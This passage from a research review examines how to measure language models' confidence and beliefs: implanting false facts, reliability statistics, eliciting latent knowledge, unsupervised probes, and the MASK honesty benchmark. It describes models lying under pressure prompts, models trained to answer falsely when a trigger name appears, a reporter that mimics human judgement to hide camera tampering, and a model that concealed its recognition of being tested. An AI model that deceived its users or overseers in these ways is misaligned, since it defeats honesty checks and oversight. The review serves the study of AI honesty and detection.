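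The system prompts worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under challenge. Direct edits did poorly on both kinds of test. Training on documents usually produced beliefs that passed both, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. For example, the model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

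That case looks like instability across question forms, but asking a model to find errors also implies that there are some, so the two requests don't give it quite the same information. That hint can't be the whole explanation, since models with more plausible implanted claims usually failed to find the error when asked the same way. How much a belief changes with the form of the question seems to depend partly on how well it fits with everything else the model has learned.

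*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of training. It trained a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a block of text containing the relevant fact, to teach it to treat facts in that block as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandoned the resulting beliefs under repeated push-back more readily than beliefs from training on documents about a single fact.

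These experiments mostly record which version of a fact a response fits, so they can't show whether the model's confidence is 60% or 95%. Two beliefs can also be equally strong but differ in stability. For example, a model might assign the same probability to "Oslo is in Norway" as to "Paris is in France" but also give some probability to Oslo being in Sweden, which makes the belief about Oslo less stable.

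In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this fragility. They take all the other statements that a model doesn't reject, suppose each one is true in turn, and count how often the original belief survives. If it survives 88 of 100 such suppositions, its stability is 0.88. They estimate the probabilities from the model's internal activations, without asking it for a number.

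When a user challenged beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of 12 models and three subject areas. A report that changes under pressure may therefore come from a real belief with weak support. But a challenge may offer new evidence, so a change after a challenge is different from one caused only by the form of the question.

### Separating the fact from the format

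The discussion so far has left two questions tangled together: whether different forms share an underlying confidence at all, and how well any one form measures it. A simple statistical model separates them. It treats each report as a sum:

$$\text{report} = \text{average} + \text{fact} + \text{format} + \text{interaction} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose the average report is 80%. The model is more confident than usual that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which adds 10 points. Labels produce lower values than other formats for every fact, which subtracts 5. They lower the value for this particular fact by another 8. Random variation adds 2, so the report is 79%.

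The −8 is the *interaction*, an effect of a particular format on a particular fact. It is the most damaging effect because it changes how the facts rank by stated confidence from one format to the next.

The size of each part is its variance across many facts and formats. In this invented example, in squared percentage points, the fact effect has a variance of 100, the interaction 300 and the noise 100. The reliability of a ranking is the share of its variance that comes from the facts. If a researcher asks about every fact once in each of *n* formats and averages the reports, it is

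$$\frac{100}{100 + (300 + 100)/n}$$

With one format, the reliability is 100/500, or 0.20. With four formats it is 0.50, and reaching 0.80 takes 16.

Repeating the question in one format is much less useful, because it averages out the noise but not the interaction. Even with unlimited repeats, the reliability can't rise above 100/400, or 0.25.

The format effect doesn't appear in this formula. If labels lower every report by 5 points, the facts stay in the same order, as long as the researcher asks about every fact in the same formats. If the researcher asks for a number for some facts and a label for others, the format effect also distorts the ranking.

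The format effect always matters for the level of confidence, such as whether a report is above a cut-off of 80%. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) therefore calculates two kinds of reliability, and the one for levels also counts the effects that are the same for every person rated. If the format effect in the example has a variance of 200, the results are:

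| Measurement | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for level |
|---|---|---|
| One format, asked once | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| One format, asked 16 times | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Four formats, each asked once | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 16 formats, each asked once | 0.80 | 0.73 |

If the formats are equally noisy, the correlation between any two of them should equal the reliability of one, which is 0.20 here. A researcher can therefore start from an observed correlation *r* and estimate how many formats would give a ranking with reliability *R*:

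$$n = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require about 28 formats at Ghosh and colleagues' correlation of 0.126, but only one at Kale's lowest figure, 0.84. The comparison is rough, partly because the two studies used different kinds of correlation.

The example also shows where the argument from instability goes wrong. When the correlation between formats is 0.20, a single report is a poor measure, but the average of 16 reports measures what the formats share fairly well. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a single report, but not to conclude that there is nothing to measure.

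Large interactions also occur in real data. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five kinds of prompt to measure models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The particular combination of model, prompt and outcome accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another. The ranking of outcomes had a reliability of 0.348 with all five kinds of prompt, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds.

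Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for that analysis. Models may also have no settled preferences about being shut down, so factual questions could produce much smaller interactions.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found a similar pattern in attempts to detect from a model's internal activations whether it recognises a test. The reliability of comparisons between models would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited variety in the prompts that define a test.

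### Checking what the formats share

Two formats can agree because both measure confidence, or because both have the same bias. For example, a model might give high numbers to anything involving a famous film, whatever the question. Two numerical formats would then correlate strongly, and this may have contributed to Kale's results. Variation caused by the measurement method is called *method variance*.

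In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect it, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The researcher measures at least two different things, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations. For language models, the two things could be confidence that a statement about a film is true and the fame of the film, with each measured once by a number and once by a label. Here are two invented sets of results:

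| Correlation | Mostly confidence | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a number and confidence as a label | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Confidence as a number and fame as a number | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Confidence as a number and fame as a label | 0.30 | 0.15 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria in a study of ergonomic assessments. Two measures of the same thing should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different things, even when those share a method. The results in the "Mostly confidence" column meet these criteria. In the other column, numerical confidence ratings correlate more strongly with numerical fame ratings than with confidence labels.

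The methods need to be quite different for this to work. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used such a matrix to compare a new personality questionnaire for language models with an established one for people. But both questionnaires rely on what a model reports about itself, so they could agree and both be wrong. The study therefore also compared the models' self-reports with ratings of their behaviour, and found a gap between the two. Similarly, at least one of the methods used to measure confidence should be based on a decision the model makes.

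### A practical test

A test of whether confidence reports express something like a belief can use fixed statements, half of them true and half false, about subjects from the famous to the obscure. The researcher asks about every statement in every form, each time in a new conversation, and repeats each form several times to measure the noise. A reasonable set of forms would be:

- a percentage
- a verbal label
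- a choice between two statements, asking which is more likely to be true
- a decision to act or not, at several stated thresholds
- a paragraph that has to discuss the statement

The first two can also vary in wording and in the direction of the scale. The decisions need thresholds on both sides of 50%, so that a general reluctance to act doesn't look like low confidence. In the choices, each statement should be paired with many others and appear first as often as second.

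How much agreement to require between question forms depends on the conclusion. A researcher can say that the model has some underlying confidence if the fact effect is clearly larger than chance would produce and predicts decisions that weren't used to estimate it. Agreement between individual question forms can still be low, as it is in people.

Relying on one form alone calls for a stricter standard, and a sensible one is a reliability for ranking of at least 0.80, estimated from forms as different as those in the list. The 0.80 threshold is a convention, and people's own reports in Li, Hale and Moore's experiments would fall far short of it. Anyone who uses a fixed cut-off, such as sending every answer below 80% to a reviewer, needs the same reliability for the level of stated confidence.

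This agreement is worthless if confidence doesn't depend on what the statement claims. A model that states 95% for everything is perfectly stable, but its fact effect is zero, so averaging over more forms can't help. As *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* notes, the same model might still give useful reports with a more detailed prompt, so the researcher should try other forms before giving up on the model.

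A large fact effect isn't enough either, because the reports might consistently depend on how famous the film is. The false statements guard against this kind of insensitivity, which Xia and colleagues measured.

Beliefs can be false, so a model can pass without being right about everything. The check against the truth should use facts the model has had ample opportunity to learn. Implanted facts provide a further check. If training on documents has made a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, its stated confidence in 450°F should rise and its confidence in 350°F should fall, however the question is asked.

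## Stated confidence and latent knowledge

A model could state the same confidence however a question is asked and still leave out relevant information it represents internally. It might use a fact for other tasks but report something else when asked about it. Researchers call such unreported information *latent knowledge*. The standard account of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center.

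Their example is an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, receives a video of the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict this video correctly, so in some sense it knows about the tampering even though the video doesn't show it.

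One solution is to ask. Developers could add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. They could train it on simple cases where people know the right answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
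- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

In simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and differ only when people would be fooled. If people mislabel some of the training examples, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

The direct translator's task is also harder than the name suggests. The predictor might represent what is at every point in the room, while a person thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between these two models of the world.

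### Why consistency isn't enough

Suppose the predictor's calculations give a 98% chance that the diamond is gone, but the video would convince almost anyone that it is safe. A researcher asks each reporter whether the diamond is safe, using several question forms:

| Question form | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | 97% |
| Label | "Almost no chance" | "Almost certain" |
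| Bet that wins one point or loses two | Declines | Accepts |
| Paragraph | Explains that the camera is showing a false picture | Describes the diamond in its usual place |

Both reporters are perfectly consistent, but only the direct translator is honest, so consistency alone can't show that a report is honest. Inconsistency is still a reason for suspicion, because an honest reporter has to be consistent across forms of the question, apart from random variation and rounding.

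Christiano and colleagues considered looking for contradictions on a much larger scale. A dishonest reporter would then need a set of answers that looks consistent to the people checking it. They suspect such a set always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. Finding it might also take little computation, because the effort depends mostly on how people model the world, whereas direct translation gets harder as the predictor becomes more complex. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give direct translation an advantage.

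Another approach is to compare cases in which the facts differ but people see the same evidence. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of a contest for solutions, describes a pair of cases with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, which a direct translator should not do, so rewarding reporters for answering differently would penalise the human simulator. However, an answer can change without becoming correct. One of the models that Xia and colleagues tested, for instance, assigned very different confidence to different types of lens and was certain of the wrong one.

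For ordinary facts, the closest parallel is a popular misconception. A language model may have learned both the misconception and the correction from its training text. If it states 95% confidence in the misconception however the question is asked, because most people would say the same, its answers will look like a stable belief. A test of whether stated confidence reflects knowledge should therefore include statements that most people get wrong but that the model has had ample opportunity to learn correctly.

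### Searching for knowledge without labels

If a model's answers can't be trusted, a researcher could look for knowledge in its activations instead. An ordinary probe needs examples that people have labelled as true or false, so it may learn to predict what people believe rather than what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels.

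CCS turns each question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No". For example, one says that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and the other says that he didn't. The model processes both, and a probe assigns each a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \bigl[\min(p^+, p^-)\bigr]^2$$

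averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Without the second term, the probe could give 0.5 to everything. Here are four possible results for the question about Fincher:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
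| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss, although the bottom row means that Fincher did not direct the film. The search can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it doesn't identify which end has the true ones, so the researcher has to determine that separately.

Even a successful probe of this kind is a poor measure of confidence. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, the probe should give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but these have a loss of 0.16, while probabilities of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however confident the model is.

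The method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten sets of questions. It was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers. The method therefore seemed to offer a way to find out what a model knows with less influence from how the question is asked.

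Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, replied that many features other than knowledge satisfy the same condition. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a person. Let *f* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set

$$p^+ = f, \qquad p^- = 1 - f$$

A probe that treats "Yes" as true for every question that mentions a person and "No" as true for every other question would have zero loss, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. In practice, the search can find only features that the activations represent clearly, but these may have nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the search could tell if film reviews were positive. When they added one of two random words to each review, the search often found the added word instead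 of the sentiment.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this happens. In most pairs, the biggest difference in the activations is that one statement contains "Yes" and the other "No". The method removes this difference before training the probe, so the probe tends to find the next most prominent difference. That difference may be knowledge, but the loss doesn't require it to be. *Cluster-norm* also tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. This can help with an irrelevant word, but it doesn't help distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of what someone else believes, because that representation would be just as consistent.

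Christiano and colleagues use more demanding criteria to recognise knowledge. They don't define it, but two of the signs they look for are that a feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking helps the model do its task. A probe can show at most that the feature tracks the fact. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

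### Models trained to answer falsely

A method for finding latent knowledge is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows what the model knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models answered truthfully when the name was absent, so they had learned to do the task, and a working probe should recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

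Across the study's 12 datasets, simple linear probes usually found the right answer regardless of what the model said, especially when they read the middle layers. The best method, which used labels, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the name lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.40, the probe would raise it to about 0.85. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method recovered 75% of the gap.

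Such a model could also pass a test of whether its stated confidence depends on the form of the question. If "Bob" appears in every prompt, the model might give the same false answer as a number, a label and a bet. The answers will differ if only some prompts include the name, but a researcher who doesn't know about the training could easily attribute the difference to the wording. Repeating the question in other formats won't reveal the problem unless one of them happens to leave out the trigger.

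The result is encouraging for efforts to find such knowledge, but the test conditions were favourable. Fine-tuning had added an error to a model that could already do the task, which may have left the right answer unusually easy to find. A model that had learned to simulate human judgement from the start might not represent the truth as separately from that judgement. The experiments also used small models, now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how well the same probes would work on current ones.

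### Whether internal signals escape question form

The prompt also changes token probabilities and activations, even though measuring them doesn't require asking the model about its confidence. For example, Noël studied probes for test recognition and found that comparisons between models depended heavily on the prompts used to build the probe.

The prompt can determine whether stated confidence looks better or worse than token probability. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of fixed answers after different prompts and compared it with the confidence the models had stated for those answers. They calculated the gap between the two for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

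After the plain question, the two signals differed in ECE by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was better. Switching to the prompt that had produced the answer changed this gap by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap itself. The gap in AUROC was 0.145 on average and changed by 0.189. By each measure, which signal was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

Switching the prompt raised average token probability from 15% to 73%, so its effect on calibration depends on how accurate the model is. An average of 73% is close to perfect for a model that is right 70% of the time, but 15% is closer for one that is right 30% of the time. The switch therefore makes token probability look much better calibrated for the first model and much worse for the second. Because increases and decreases in the ECE gap offset each other, the average signed change across all 20 combinations was small,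 even though the gap moved a lot in most of them.

The effect on AUROC was more uniform. Kim and Kang built up the prompt in stages to see which part mattered:

| Text before the answer | Token AUROC | Stated AUROC minus token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| Plain question, with "Answer:" moved to the model's turn | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| Instruction to give only a short answer | 0.721 | −0.019 |
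| Request for a short answer and a probability | 0.757 | −0.055 |

Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short answer, and asking for a probability added little. This is probably because a chat model would often answer a plain question with a sentence, so it would be unlikely to begin with a bare name. For the same reason, the plain question is a questionable baseline. With the short-answer instruction as the baseline instead, the shift falls to 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and which signal is better never clearly changes.

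Kim and Kang's main figures are therefore better evidence of how much an unsuitable prompt can distort the comparison than of how much the comparison varies among sensible prompts. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models and found almost no correlation between stated confidence and token probability on individual questions, but another prompt might have given a different correlation there too.

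### Supplying the answer

Kim and Kang also tested what stated confidence itself responds to. They put an answer of their choice in the model's turn, without saying who wrote it, and let the model add only the probability. This is how confidence differed between answers to the same question:

| Answers compared | Average difference in confidence |
|---|---|
| Usual form of a right answer, and another accepted form | 11.4 points |
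| Right answer, and another model's wrong answer | 5.6 points |
| The model's own wrong answer, and another model's wrong answer | 4.4 points |

Stated confidence depended about twice as much on how a right answer was written as on whether the answer was right, though the comparison of written forms used only one of the four datasets. Where the two accepted forms differed, the gap in confidence was 15.2 points. Both forms name the same thing, so the gap looks like an effect of wording alone, but a careful respondent might also wonder whether a grader would accept an unusual name.

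The models gave the right answer more confidence than the plausible wrong one in only 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46%, and less in 22%. Their average confidence fell to 18% when the supplied answer belonged to a different question, so they weren't simply approving any answer.

On questions the model had got wrong, it stated about as much confidence in its own answer as in the right one. This is some evidence against hidden knowledge on those questions, because a model that recognised the right answer should have rated it higher. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the stated number may leave out information in the activations. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, for example, a probe separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than the models' labels did.

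### Components that inflate confidence

Even if stated confidence moves this easily, something stable inside the network might still produce it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Before a model wrote its rating, the researchers measured how strongly it leaned towards a high one by subtracting its average raw score for the numbers 0 to 30 from its average for 70 to 99.

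The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced only the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. In many cases, the model then favoured a high confidence rating less strongly, even though the answer was now correct. They used these cases to trace which connections in the network had supported the original high rating.

A small part of the network was responsible for most of the leaning towards high numbers. In the Qwen model, removing 3,000 of about 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of it. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and eight of the top ten were the same across three sets of questions.

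To test the effect of wording, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with three other requests for confidence, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" The top ten components for these requests included eight, seven and six of the original ten. Ten components chosen at random from the 612 in this model would include less than one of the original ten on average.

Chance may be too easy a comparison, because later layers are close to the output and could matter for almost any task. A better comparison is the set of components involved in recalling the fact itself, which shared only about three of its top ten with the components behind the confidence rating. The overlap between wordings therefore seems specific to confidence. The size of the effect was much less stable, differing by a factor of three between wordings. This test covered only one model and one dataset.

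These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model has said, regardless of whether it is true, which makes them less useful than a measure of knowledge would be. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with another spelling of the right answer, a plausible wrong answer, or something irrelevant. The model's leaning towards high numbers fell by about the same amount each time.

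However, Zhao and colleagues had selected only cases in which the right answer lowered the model's confidence. When they separately traced cases in which it raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. The network may therefore have other components that do respond to whether an answer is correct, and the stable part they found could be a bias added to a more informative signal.

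Weakening the components improved calibration. On one dataset, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. A slightly weaker intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger intervention must have made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard statistical correction of the stated numbers reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network, so the intervention is mainly useful as evidence that these components help cause the high ratings.

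It isn't clear that other forms of confidence depend on the same components. The features that Mazzaccara and colleagues found behind hedging strongly affected words such as "might" but had almost no effect on the numbers a small model chose.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

Another way to look for a stable internal state is to test whether it affects what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined when GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models decline to answer, using 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The researchers first required each model to answer every question, and measured its confidence both from its token probabilities and by separately asking it to choose one of ten confidence classes. They then asked the questions again with an added option to abstain.

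Token probability from the first round was the best predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain in the second, about ten times as important as the question's difficulty or subject matter. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. The researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain, so the option to abstain can't have influenced the measurement.

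But the relationship was fairly weak. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. This may be partly because of the prompt. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt included a warning that some might not, so a model could abstain because it had rejected every option as wrong.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed Gemma's activations while it was deciding whether to answer. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it on new questions. Gemma normally abstained 28% of the time. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

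This is a large effect, but the way the researchers defined high confidence makes it hard to interpret. They ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The resulting direction may contain a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in an answer, and pushing along it would change the abstention rate whichever of the two was responsible. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for deciding. It has the same weakness, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Building the direction from the first round, when abstaining wasn't an option, would give a cleaner test.

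Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence can therefore help researchers predict what a model will do, even when it is a poor guide to whether the model is right.

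The researchers then trained a linear probe on Gemma's activations from just before it answered. The probe predicted 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. Adding either measure to the activations did not improve predictions of the other. They conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. The results fit that conclusion, but thousands of activations will often contain more information than a single number, and the finding doesn't show that the internal state is a single degree of confidence.

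The same activations showed no sign of hidden knowledge about the answers. A probe on them separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability. By contrast, the models that answered falsely about "Bob" had the right answers in their activations. There may be little latent knowledge to find when a model doesn't know something, though a more complex probe, or one that read other parts of the network, might have found more.

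The link between confidence and decisions also depended on wording. In a final test, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They used the one that produced the most abstentions. A model may therefore have a usable internal signal that doesn't affect its decisions under some wordings.

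### Where interpretability stands

By late 2026, researchers at the major AI companies were focusing less on explaining everything that happens inside a network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team had moved from that goal towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

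One reason for the change is that what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model does more of its reasoning internally, its stated confidence may also reflect considerations it doesn't write down.

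A promising recent approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

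Like contrast-consistent search, this method needs no labels for what is true, and it raises a similar question about what the training rewards. A description can help rebuild an activation without describing it accurately, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly encourages accuracy. Their evidence for the method is that the descriptions became more informative during training and helped automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

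According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. They also don't solve the problem of question form. A researcher would still have to convert a description such as "seems unsure of the date" into a degree of confidence, just like a hedge in a paragraph. The activation behind the description also comes from a particular prompt. A researcher could test whether such descriptions reflect what the model knows by collecting activations for the same true and false statements under several question forms, and checking whether the descriptions change with the statement or with the form.

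## Confidence reports in honesty audits

An honesty audit tests whether a model asserts what it believes, so the auditor has to measure the model's beliefs as well as check its assertions. A model that names Sofia Coppola as the director of *Fight Club* may be mistaken, but if it believes David Fincher directed the film, it may be lying. A true statement can also be a lie if the speaker thinks it is false.

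*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. It criticises earlier honesty tests that compare a model's answers only with the facts, because a model can look more honest on them just by knowing more.

### How MASK measures belief

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer and includes a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model a reason to say something false. In one example from Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the version in the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, the model plays a press officer who must protect a man's reputation "by any means necessary", and a user then asks whether the man committed voter fraud.

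The test compares the model's reply with its belief as follows:

1. In a separate conversation without pressure, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times.
2. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, the model also answers two related questions.
3. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
4. Another language model reads every reply and records which answer it gives, if any.
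5. A program compares the pressured answer with the neutral one. If they differ, it records a lie.

If a model's neutral answers conflict, MASK classifies the model as having no belief about the proposition and doesn't record a lie. It also doesn't record a lie if the model evades the question under pressure. Ren and colleagues checked the automated procedure against their own labels for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time.

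In 274 of MASK's public scenarios, the prompt supplies the relevant fact, and MASK assumes that the model believes it instead of measuring the model's belief.

### Results and current scores

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found lying rates between 13% and 63%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave more consistent neutral answers, so there were more scenarios in which the test could record a lie. When Ren and colleagues excluded scenarios without a consistent belief, the link between computing power and lying weakened but didn't disappear.

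Some newer models score much higher. The usual honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, and the top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* is 96.3%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), however, gives about 45% for the model it covers and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old pattern, but two were much more honest than their computing power would predict.

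Part of the improvement may come from the age of the scenarios. Scale Labs explains that people wrote the pressure prompts against particular models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts written against a newer model might pressure it more effectively.

### False alarms

MASK's neutral and pressured questions often differ in more than pressure. In the voter-fraud example, the neutral question tells the model to think through its reasoning before answering yes or no, while the pressure prompt tells it to answer yes or no and "Literally say nothing else." A model that needs written reasoning to recall the case correctly could answer the pressure prompt differently even without an incentive to protect anyone.

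Other scenarios have the opposite mismatch. In these, the model has to write an article or finish a draft, and the test compares that text with the model's answers to short neutral questions. Ul Islam and colleagues found that small models often change their answers between short and long forms without any pressure. An auditor who compared such answers would record many of these changes as lies, although MASK's repeated questions might filter out some of them.

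Reasoning also affects the honesty score. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% normally and 82% with extended reasoning. The extra reasoning may give the model more opportunity to decide against lying, or it may reduce accidental errors. It doesn't always help, since o3-mini scores between 47% and 50% at all three levels of reasoning effort.

Restricting the reply can also cause a false statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe an early version of another test, in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It would probably have refused if the format had allowed that, and it is unlikely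 to have intended to deceive, since it explained what it was doing.

Random variation also causes false alarms. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, with or without pressure. It will say "yes" three times in a row about 51% of the time (0.8³), and its pressured answer will be "no" in a fifth of those cases. MASK would therefore record lies in about 10% of such scenarios before the related questions filter any out, even though pressure had no effect. An auditor can measure this by asking the neutral question a fourth time and counting how often the answer contradicts the first three.

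However, random variation can't explain most of the recorded lies. Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a scenario as a lie if any run contained one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 27% to 42%. If every scenario had carried the same independent 27% risk on each run, the rate would have been about 95%, so the lies were concentrated in particular scenarios. The form of the questions could still be a cause, because a mismatch between two questions is the same on every run.

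### Missed lies

The test can miss a lie about something other than the proposition being tested. Smith and colleagues give an example in which a church's AI assistant knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The assistant admits that they are, then invents reassuring details, such as that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK counts the answer as honest because it checks only the proposition that the staff know about the rodents. This problem is more likely in long answers, which have room for more claims.

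The check for a consistent belief can also miss lies. One of the related questions in the voter-fraud example begins "Isn't it clear that" and suggests that the accusations are political attacks. Takayama and colleagues found that models often agree more readily with questions worded this way. A model that agrees will contradict its answer to the neutral question, so the check will classify it as having no belief. If it then denies the fraud under pressure, the denial won't count as a lie.

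These related questions vary the form of the belief question, with one open-ended and another leading. But the test uses them only to decide whether the model has a belief, and doesn't match their form to that of the pressure prompt.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Some statements that MASK records as lies may be fiction. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether the documents the agent is guarding are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and gives a false assurance. An actor who speaks false lines isn't lying, because the audience knows the play is fiction. It is hard to tell whether Gemini was doing something similar.

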